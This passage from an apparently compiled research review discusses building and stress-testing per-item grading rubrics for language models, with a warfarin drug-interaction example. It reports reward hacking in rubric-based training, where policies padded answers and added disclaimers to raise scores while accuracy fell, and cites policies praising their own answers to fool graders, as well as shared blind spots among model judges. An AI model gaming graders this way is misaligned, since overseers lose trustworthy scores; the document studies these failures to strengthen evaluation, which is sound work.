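Consolidation can work well for a general rubric. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), criteria consolidated from several GPT-4o runs predicted behavioural outcomes better than the criteria from individual runs. But the goal there was six broad dimensions that apply to all feedback. A per-item rubric also needs details that matter for only one question.

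### A merging procedure that keeps origins

Experts are better placed than a vote to judge a rare criterion, because recognising a requirement is easier than thinking of it. A pharmacist who reads "stop simvastatin" will know at once that it belongs. But she cannot read 400 candidates for every question, so the procedure should save her time for the decisions that software makes badly:

1. **Label every criterion.** Record the model family and the draft it came from. If the expert has locked her own list, add it to the pool as another source.
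2. **Group criteria that test the same thing.** *PReMISE* (2026) offers a good rule, which is to merge two criteria only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. It also limits each merger to five criteria. The clotting test and "advises monitoring" would stay separate, because the reply about blood pressure meets only one of them.
3. **Copy one of the original wordings.** Choose the most specific accurate version and do not let a model write a new one. Keep the other versions on file.
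4. **Combine the labels.** Count families, not drafts, so that five drafts from one model count as one source.
5. **Send single-source criteria to the expert.** Hide which model wrote them. She keeps each one unless a fully adequate answer could fail it.
6. **Send contradictions to the expert as well,** however many sources support each side.
7. **Spot-check the rest.** Several models can share an unnecessary or mistaken criterion.
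8. **Set the weights last,** according to importance and not to the number of sources.

Some existing systems record where each criterion came from. *APTER* (2026) preserves the identifiers of the expert criteria behind each rubric while models merge, check and reword it. The merging prompt in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) requires the model to list which of two sources each criterion came from. By contrast, Karkehabadi and colleagues kept only the first origin of each duplicate, so they could not tell whether different searches had found the same requirement or one search had found it more than once.

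In the warfarin pool, four of the nine criteria appear in only one draft. The pharmacist keeps two of them, the clotting test and the simvastatin warning, and rejects the other two, the explanation of how clarithromycin works and the advice to stop warfarin. The criterion for a friendly opening appears in two drafts, so it stays in the rubric unless she catches it in the spot check. If her own list is in the pool, it adds the criterion about muscle pain and dark urine, which none of the models proposed.

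If a larger pool contains too many single-source criteria for her to read, she could start with those whose omission would do the most harm, such as warnings about other medicines, and sample the rest. She should keep reading if she accepts many of the sampled criteria. No published study seems to have compared this procedure with the union or a vote using the same drafts.

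## Can a search for wrong answers that pass the rubric expose its gaps?

It can, if whoever checks the answers recognises what is wrong with them. Searching for wrong answers that pass has improved model-written rubrics more than asking a model to criticise the rubrics. But models do most of the checking in these searches, so some gaps stay hidden.

A missing criterion is easier to notice when reading a wrong answer that passes the rubric than when reading the rubric itself. A pharmacist who had skimmed and approved the five-line warfarin rubric would still object at once to a full-mark reply that tells the patient to keep taking simvastatin. Adversarial testing deliberately produces the kind of reply that training can produce by accident, and does so before the rubric is used.

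### Training as an unintended search

If a rubric gives full marks to some kind of poor answer, the policy may produce one by chance during training and then learn to repeat it. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises but the answers don't improve or even get worse.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward hacking comes from the rubric and how much from the grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. Three stronger models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded its answers.

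With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, many of the gains were grading errors. All three stronger models rejected 39% of the policy's newly gained credit early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

Better grading did not solve the problem, though. When the three models judged the medical answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

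| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kind of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Over training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

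A criterion that rewards mentioning something gives the policy an incentive to add text but none to leave anything out. Under the warfarin rubric, for example, a reply could add ten more drug warnings, half of them false, and lose no points for accuracy. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) singles out criteria that begin "mentions that...", because an answer can satisfy them with a keyword and still be unhelpful.

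The number of incorrect claims rose during training. But answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria did not have a larger share of incorrect claims, so the policy probably made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

The gap between the two sets of judgments may be somewhat exaggerated. When the models judged without the rubric, their instructions were to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which counts against the trained policy's style. No people rated the answers, and the team trained only one policy per setting.

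The conflict was also weaker on HealthBench. On 33% of the HealthBench prompts where both sets of judgments had a clear winner, the rubric favoured the trained policy while the judges without it favoured the original model. The figure for RubricHub prompts was 70%. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, which fits the explanation, although the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

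Most of the qualities these rubrics failed to protect were general ones, such as accuracy and brevity, which a developer could cover with standard penalties. But a gap like the missing simvastatin warning is specific to one question, so someone has to look for it in that question's rubric.

### How RubricArmor attacks and repairs a rubric

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated that search. Their system, RubricArmor, works on one question at a time:

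1. **Draft.** A model writes a rubric from the question alone.
2. **Attack.** An attacker sees the question and the rubric. It writes a complete answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task, and it names the defect.
3. **Grade.** The grader marks the answer against each criterion. If the answer falls short of full marks, the attacker can revise it.
4. **Confirm.** A quality judge reads the question, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric or the scores. It decides whether the defect is real and whether it does substantial harm.
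5. **Repair.** A model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
6. **Check the repair.** The grader marks the same answer again, and it must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer then checks that it fails because of the defect, that the other valid criteria survive, and that the new rubric does not exclude valid answers.

The process then starts again from the repaired rubric. It ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair.

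Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of France. The draft rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The judge can confirm the error without seeing the rubric, and the repair adds a check on the location. If the new rubric has two criteria, the same answer scores 1/2.

If the new criterion were "States that Paris is in Europe", it would catch the error but also fail the correct answer "Paris". Wording it as "Does not place Paris outside Europe" would catch the error and still pass the short answer. Neither version would catch a false claim about the city's population, so the attacker could try that next. A general ban on false statements would catch both errors, but the grader would have to know the facts.

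In the warfarin case, the attacker could write a reply that recommends checking blood pressure at home and says to take simvastatin as usual, and the grader would give it full marks. If the judge confirmed both defects, the repairs would tighten the "advises monitoring" criterion and add one for the simvastatin warning. The method can therefore find both underspecified and missing criteria.

Hiding the rubric from the judge is a sensible precaution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Curse of Knowledge* that a judge given a rubric tends to overlook whatever the rubric leaves out. They altered pieces of creative writing to exploit gaps in the scoring rubric. Depending on the judge, this raised the score noticeably for 15–29% of the pieces, compared with 4–19% without the alteration. In role-playing tasks, the effect appeared only in the two judges that were reasoning models.

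### What the attacks add

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, measuring how often the better answer scored higher. They used Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite for every role except the grader, which was GPT-4.1-mini. They also tested two partial versions of the method. In one, the attacker described possible defects but wrote no answer. In the other, it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect.

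| Version | Average accuracy | Accuracy on Chat-Hard, one of the nine sets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct draft | 70.11% | 74.67% |
| Defects described, no answer written | 71.69% | 69.08% |
| Answers written without intended defects | 72.80% | 70.83% |
| Full method | 77.09% | 78.73% |

The best rival method averaged 73.97%. Asking the model to criticise its own rubric helped only a little on average and made the rubrics worse on Chat-Hard. As with the clinical notes, models seem to find faults more reliably when they have something specific to check. But neither partial version used the quality judge, so some of the full method's advantage may come from confirming the defects rather than from the attacks.

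The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. On JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66. Extra length therefore does not explain the gain, and many repairs probably tightened existing criteria instead of adding new ones.

The gains were also uneven, with accuracy rising by 12 to 13 points on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and maths questions but by only about 2 to 4 on the chat and safety sets. JudgeBench questions have objectively correct answers, and the repair instructions require each criterion to state the facts or values needed to apply it. Some repaired rubrics may therefore have done better because they now contained the solution. Adding the solution is useful, but it is different from discovering a requirement nobody had thought of. The smaller gains on chat and safety are probably a better guide to open-ended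 work.

Training with the repaired rubrics also produced better policies. The team trained three small models on 2,000 everyday user requests with each kind of rubric. Across three general benchmarks, RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table shows results for one of those benchmarks, AlpacaEval, and for HealthBench-Hard, which tests health, a subject the training did not target. The AlpacaEval score is how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to another model's, adjusted for length.

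| Policy | Rubrics used for training | AlpacaEval | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 15.6 | 25.2 |
| | Direct draft | 18.2 | 25.4 |
| | RubricArmor | 24.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| | Direct draft | 30.2 | 29.6 |
| | RubricArmor | 33.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| | Direct draft | 41.7 | 36.0 |
| | RubricArmor | 42.4 | 37.9 |

Yang and colleagues used their own method to calculate HealthBench-Hard scores, so the scores can't be compared with those from other studies. The results are still encouraging because RubricArmor never saw the physicians' criteria. For Qwen2.5-7B, completeness rose from 13.6 to 18.4 with RubricArmor, compared with 15.2 with direct drafts. For Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three policies, the advantage over direct drafts on AlpacaEval shrank to 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be noise.

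### Why an outside check matters

When models do all the checking, nothing records the defects they miss. Qin and colleagues therefore built ImpossibleRubrics around a separate standard. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a few documents and requires a conclusion they cannot support. Each task also has a certificate, a structured list of what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim. A model checked each task without seeing its certificate, and a team member then inspected every certificate by hand.

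The test resembles the one in *Many Voices, One Reward*, where GPT-4o wrote poor answers to pass each rubric, but here a certificate defines what counts as a bad answer:

1. A generator writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. An attacker writes an answer to score as highly as possible on that rubric.
3. A grader scores this answer and a prepared honest one.
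4. A checker decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One question requires a definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. In a rubric written by Anthropic's Sonnet, one criterion gives full credit for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that having no trials means the probability is zero. The attacker's reply of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest reply, which explained that the documents give no basis for a number, scored 36. That criterion was mistaken, and training on the rubric would have taught the policy to invent a figure.

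Eleven generators wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. The table shows six of these generators, with two fixed rubrics for comparison. At least two of three reference generators had failed on each of the 45 hard tasks, so high rates are expected there.

| Source of the rubric | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
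| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | not tested | 64% |
| Rubric written from the certificate | not tested | 0% |

Seven of the eleven generators did worse on the hard tasks than the generic rubric, which rewards decisive, well-cited answers and penalises hedging. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can guide an attacker. The criterion "State the threshold", for instance, shows which unsupported claim will earn points.

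The rubrics written from the certificates show that these tasks can be graded properly when the rubric writer has the right information. But the certificates also defined what counted as a violation, so this success was partly built in.

A general reminder to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less. When Qin and colleagues gave it to generators, exploitation on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

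A deliberate attack also exposes gaps that ordinary answers do not. Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 of the hard tasks without seeing the rubric. For five tasks, none of its answers was honest. For the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. Training involves a much longer search, so it may expose more of the gaps, but Qin and colleagues did not train a policy.

The choice of checker matters more than the choice of attacker, at least in this benchmark. With rubrics by Opus 5, replacing Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 as the attacker changed the number of exploited hard tasks only from 16 to 15. The team then kept the GPT-5.5 attacks and their scores and changed only the checker:

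| Checker | Exploited, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 15 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 30 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 |

All three checkers received the certificates. The other two flagged every attack that Opus 5 flagged, plus many more. Nobody has established which checker was right. If GPT-5.6-sol was right, a repair process that relied on Opus 5 would leave 19 of the 34 faulty rubrics unrepaired. If Opus 5 was right, a process that relied on GPT-5.6-sol would change 19 rubrics that had not failed.

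### Searching before training or during it

A developer can add criteria during training by watching what the policy does rather than imagining what it might do. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) began with human-written rubrics. Before each policy update, they paired eight of the policy's current answers to a question with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini compared each pair and turned differences that the rubric did not cover into new criteria. After duplicates were removed, this added about eight criteria per question.

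Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The only criterion rewards saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another comments on the solubility of calcium carbonate. Both get full marks. They treat the claim about specificity as a useful point that the rubric misses. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding that claim would reward an error. Someone still has to know which answer is right after a comparison shows how they differ.

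The added criteria improved training for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Rubric used for training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Unseen human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, fixed | 46.4 | 28.0 | 61.0 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 62.9 |
| Plus criteria drawn from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 63.2 |

Adjusting for length shrinks the gain from 8.6 to 2.4 points, so much of it may come from longer answers. The gain on unseen human rubrics is similar, at 2.2 points. It is still notable because annotators were told to make the original rubrics exhaustive.

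Rezaei and colleagues also give a formula for why missing criteria matter. Let g be the direction in which training would push the policy if the rubric were complete, and ĝ the direction in which it does push. Then

‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ S · Σ|wⱼ|

The sum is the total weight of the missing criteria, and S measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. If the simvastatin warning deserves a weight of 5 and the advice on muscle pain a weight of 3, the sum is 8, and adding the warning to the rubric reduces it to 3. The formula sets only an upper limit on the error. A missing criterion does no harm if every answer already meets it, and adding a mistaken criterion can increase the error.

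Searching during training can respond to behaviour that an attacker working before training might not foresee. For example, Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier research in which policies learned to praise their own answers, such as by saying that the advice that followed was the most relevant, and this often fooled the grader.

But the method depends on the answers that the policy happens to give. Under its instructions, o3-mini must base each new criterion on one of the two answers and not add its own knowledge. This keeps out invented requirements, but it also keeps out the simvastatin warning unless one of the sampled answers mentions simvastatin. An attacker working before training, by contrast, can write an answer that the policy has never produced.

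Yang and colleagues describe two later methods that change the rubric during training. EvoRubrics (2026) updates the rubric generator alongside the policy at each step. Rubric Dropout (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. This may make a gap harder to exploit, but it cannot add a missing criterion.

The two approaches should work well together, with attacks before training to fix the gaps a model can anticipate and comparisons during training to catch the rest. Yang and colleagues did not compare against an online method, so it is unclear how much each approach would add to the other.

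### When the judge does not recognise the defect

In RubricArmor, the same model drafts the rubric, attacks it, judges the attacks, repairs the rubric and reviews the repairs. Only the grader is a different model, and its instructions are to apply the criteria and add nothing. The rubric gains the simvastatin warning only if the attacker generates an attack based on the interaction and the judge detects the interaction.

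| Attacker thinks of the interaction | Judge recognises it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The repair adds the warning |
| Yes | No | The judge rejects the attack and the rubric stays as it was |
| No | Yes | Nothing, because the judge rules only on the defect that the attacker named |
| No | No | Nothing |

Asking a model to write a harmful answer, like changing its role, may elicit knowledge of an interaction that it omitted from its draft, and the same model can then confirm the defect. This probably explains much of RubricArmor's improvement, since the rubrics improved without outside information. If the model never learned about the interaction, more rounds of attack will not help. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can carry over into the rubric, and call for stronger ways to confirm defects.

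A judge from another model family would reject some false alarms and might confirm defects that the first model rated as doubtful. Its benefit is limited, though, because it is instructed to consider only the alleged defect and ignore unrelated errors. A judge able to detect the simvastatin problem would therefore not report it if the attacker had alleged only a blood pressure problem. The judge should be free to report any serious fault in the answer. Even then, it may miss the same errors as the attacker, because errors are often correlated across families.

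A run of failed attacks is also weak evidence that a rubric is complete. RubricArmor stops after three rounds without an accepted repair, which can happen because the rubric is sound or because the attacker can't find the remaining gaps. Some attackers refuse the task. In one of Qin and colleagues' trials, the attacker had to argue falsely that an answerable question could not be answered, and in 11 of 36 cases it gave the correct answer instead.

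### An expert or a source document as judge

An expert can replace the model judge without writing the attacks. The pharmacist would read answers that earned full marks and say what was wrong with them. She should be free to name any defect, and she should also see some full-mark answers that the model judge had cleared. Otherwise, she would never see the answers whose defects the model had missed.

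The attacker should also give explicit advice on every detail in the question, including those it considers unimportant. A reply that never mentions simvastatin has the same gap as the rubric, and the pharmacist could overlook it, just as physicians overlooked most of the omissions in drafted messages. If the attacker has to address the drug, it might write "take your simvastatin as usual" without knowing that this is dangerous, and the pharmacist would catch the mistake. No published work appears to have tested this.

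A source document can partly serve the same purpose. The prescribing information for simvastatin warns against taking it with clarithromycin, so a judge with that document could confirm the defect even if it had never learned about the interaction. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* uses retrieved passages at an earlier stage, so rubrics can require specific clinical values that the passages support. But someone has to retrieve the right document. A search for "clarithromycin and warfarin" might miss simvastatin, whereas a rule to look up every medicine in the question would find it.

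The judge should use the document to check claims, not as a model answer. Li and colleagues found that judges given a reference answer favour replies that follow it, even where following it is inappropriate. When pieces of creative writing were altered to follow the reference, the scores of 19–53% of them rose noticeably, depending on the judge.

Some criteria don't need a judge's opinion. For questions about images, Yu and colleagues have a model extract a value from the answer, such as a time or a position, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that value instead of extracting the one in the answer. The same method could check a drug dose. This prevents a lenient grader from passing a wrong value, but somebody still has to decide that the dose matters and supply the right figure.

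### Repairs that penalise valid answers

Each repair makes a rubric stricter, and some make it too strict. If the attacker's reply recommends checking blood pressure at home in place of a clotting test, a careless repair might add the criterion "Does not recommend monitoring blood pressure". The bad reply would now fail, but so would a good reply that recommended both the clotting test and blood pressure monitoring. Requiring a clotting test within days of starting the antibiotic would fail only the bad reply.

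This may be what happened in the partial version of RubricArmor that described defects without writing answers. It was 5.6 points less accurate on Chat-Hard than the direct drafts, and Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed defects penalised valid answers. The full method relies on the reviewer to prevent this. After each repair, the method regrades the bad answer but no good ones.

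*Recursive Reward Improvement* compares each attack with an honest answer, which the attacking model writes without seeing the rubric. The system accepts a repair to the rubric only if a new attack has a smaller advantage over the honest answer than before. It makes at most two rounds of repairs and then uses every task for training, including those whose rubrics the attacker can still beat.

The weakness is that the same model writes the honest answer. If that model can't identify the interaction, its honest answer will omit the simvastatin warning too. Both answers would then fail a correct new criterion, and the system might reject the criterion because it doesn't favor the honest answer.

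To refine a general rubric, *PReMISE* collects bad answers that passed each criterion, good answers that failed it, and borderline cases. A model then proposes edits from a fixed list, such as stating when the criterion applies or what should not earn credit. An edit must make the rubric harder to fool without letting the judges' reliability fall below a set level. If no edit qualifies, the criterion stays the same.

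For a per-item rubric, a small set of good answers could serve the same purpose. For the warfarin question, the pharmacist might approve a short reply, a detailed one, and one that takes a different but acceptable approach, such as asking the doctor for another antibiotic. The grader would mark all three after every repair. If one lost points, the pharmacist would decide whether the new criterion was too strict or the reply had been missing something.

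## What remains when all the models share the same gap?

If no model would propose a requirement, the rubric will lack it, no matter how many models draft, merge or attack the criteria. Only a source outside the models can supply it, such as an expert, a document, or evidence of what happened to people who followed the advice. Nobody seems to have measured how many requirements all the models miss. On other tasks, models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so the number is probably not small.

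### How much three models can miss together

Suppose a task needs 100 criteria and each of three models misses 30 of them. If the misses are independent, all three miss 0.3³ = 2.7% of the criteria on average, so pooling their drafts recovers most of what each model missed.

Now suppose that half of each model's misses come from a common gap, made up of 15 criteria that no model would think of. Each model also misses 15 of the other 85, or 17.6%, and these misses are independent. The share that all three miss is then

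0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176³ ≈ 15.5%

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general formula, which he applies to questions that every model answers wrongly:

β(m) = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

Here β(m) is the share of criteria that all m models miss, π is the size of the common gap, and a is the chance that one model misses a criterion outside it. Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves π unchanged.

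| Number of models | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if half come from a common gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.0% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 15.0% |

Adding a second model helps a lot, adding a third helps a little, and all further models together remove less than half a percentage point. A limit like this could explain the small gain from pooling in RubricHub, but there are other possible explanations.

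A 30% miss rate is plausible. A single call to GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 22% of the expert criteria on legal tasks, and the best method in RubricBench missed 46% under a stricter matching rule. The assumption that half the misses are shared is only for illustration. Comparing the drafts would not show the true share, because capture-recapture underestimates the total when both lists lack the same items. From any two of these drafts, it would estimate 85 needed criteria instead of 100.

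Adding an expert reduces the share of missing criteria much more than adding another model does. If the expert also misses 30% of the criteria, independently of the models, about 4.6% remain missing.

| Who contributes criteria | Missed by everyone |
|---|---|
| Three models | 15.5% |
| One model and one expert | 9.0% |
| Three models and one expert | 4.6% |
| Any number of models and one expert | at least 4.5% |
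| Three models and two independent experts | 1.4% |
| Three models and one expert who misses 60% of the common gap | 9.1% |

In the last row, an expert who tends to overlook the same things as the models leaves twice as many criteria missing as an independent expert does.

Researchers usually report how strongly the errors of two models correlate, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. Chen proves that these pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models all fail. In the example, the correlation between any two models is 0.41. With that correlation and the same 30% miss rate, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 5.3% to 17.6%.

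### Why model families overlap

One cause of shared gaps is shared training text, which covers some subjects badly. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about ten features of each of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items. Independent errors would produce that many only if each model got nearly half of its answers wrong.

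Models also learn from one another's output when a developer uses another model to write training material or when model-written text spreads across the web. Outsiders usually can't tell how much this happens. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but models this similar may count as one family even when they come from different companies.

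Similar feedback may add to the overlap. Developers adjust their models using ratings of answers, and if raters everywhere reward a clear layout and rarely notice a missing drug warning, no developer's model learns to include the warning. The one direct test does not support this explanation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained three small open models with GRPO and found that the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But they trained only small add-ons to the models, which is very different from the feedback training of a commercial model.

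Some knowledge is missing from the training text of every model. A regulator may have issued a drug warning last week. The patient's clinic may do blood tests only on Tuesdays, which matters if he needs one within days. And an experienced pharmacist may know things no one has written down, such as which instructions patients tend to misread.

Many omissions are details that a model can recover by searching the documents again. On one legal development task, Karkehabadi and colleagues found that 40% of the remaining misses were names or numerical details left out of the criteria, twice the share that required knowledge from outside the documents.

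### Shared errors on questions with known answers

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, Stanford's leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% of the time on HELM. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%.

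More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher on HELM and 5 points higher on HuggingFace. Coming from the same company added 2.2 points on HELM and 6.6 on HuggingFace.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA:

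κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is calculated from the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it also reflects the models' confidence. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. CAPA is 0 for models that agree no more than expected and rises as their mistakes become more alike. It was higher for more capable models.

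Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but a correlation of 0.35–0.65 remained after controlling for it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate. Similar models may therefore miss the same faults when checking each other's work, and this risk applies to RubricArmor, where one model fills nearly every role.

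Current models also share errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert this into a number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

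Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. On this measure, three judges from three companies provide little more independent evidence than one.

Using models from different families reduces the overlap in some studies but not in others. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images, and Chen's figures here come from 15 models that answer text questions.

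| Study | Error correlation, same developer or family | Different developers or families |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones*, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models as judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Models also tend to share errors on open-ended numerical questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough estimates of unknown quantities. Different models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65 once extreme values no longer dominated the calculation, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, too few to explain the result.

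In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1–0.3 as typical for human forecasters. That range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

Some pairs of models are exceptions because their answers are much less correlated. On the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one group of models had an average correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 with each other. In the forecasting study, models from the same two developers had a correlation of 0.74, so a pair that differs on one kind of task may not differ on another.

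Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. The small models were right about 66% of the time, so many of their extra errors probably come from a lack of ability. A weak model's draft may contain criteria that the leading models omit, but it will probably contain more bad ones too.

Chen measured what matters most for a common gap, which is how often every model fails on the same question.

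| Task | Questions that all models got wrong |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 67 models | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming problems, 18 models | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | None |
| The same science questions without the options | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

For mathematics, a standard statistical model using only the correlations between pairs of models predicted a shared failure rate of 2.1%, less than half the observed rate. However, some of the 17 shared failures may be grading errors. A program did the grading, and the best model scored only 83.6% on a test that leading models had largely solved by then.

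The science questions are the most relevant to rubrics because only their format changed. Removing the options lowered average accuracy from 66% to 51% and meant that no model could get the answer right by guessing among them. Writing a rubric is more like answering without options. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide omissions that models share, since a model might answer correctly if asked whether simvastatin is safe with clarithromycin, yet never mention the interaction in a draft.

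Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate shared gaps. A question may include a tempting wrong option that misleads every model, but a model writing rubric criteria from scratch sees no such option. Shared errors on these tests are good evidence that models from different developers are not independent, but they do not show what fraction of rubric criteria all the models would miss.

Stronger models may omit less. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes results from the GAMUT benchmark, which tested fourteen leading models on long written answers. Omissions made up about two-thirds of the weakest models' failures and over a quarter of the strongest models' failures. These are shares of all failures, so they do not show whether different models left out the same things.

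### Do similar answers show similar gaps?

When a request has no single right answer, models from different developers often give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. A program scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on model-written text as possible causes, but say the exact causes are unclear.

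Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these scores show. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and these scored only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format, so Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median score of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them passed 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence.

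Some of the effect remained under this stricter test, since the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that the answers about time were concentrated. In original data that the first team shared, 90.2% of answers used the river. But they reject the first team's description of two main clusters, a river and a weaver, because only 3.3% of answers mentioned weaving and the rest used many other images. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its reference is not a matched baseline.

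Neither team compared the models with people, who have also long described time as a river. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using 390 prompts in 13 languages. Answers from different models scored 0.750 for similarity, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. The comparison included only about three human answers per prompt and no proprietary models. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones, and the team checked the effect of length only for repeated answers from one model.

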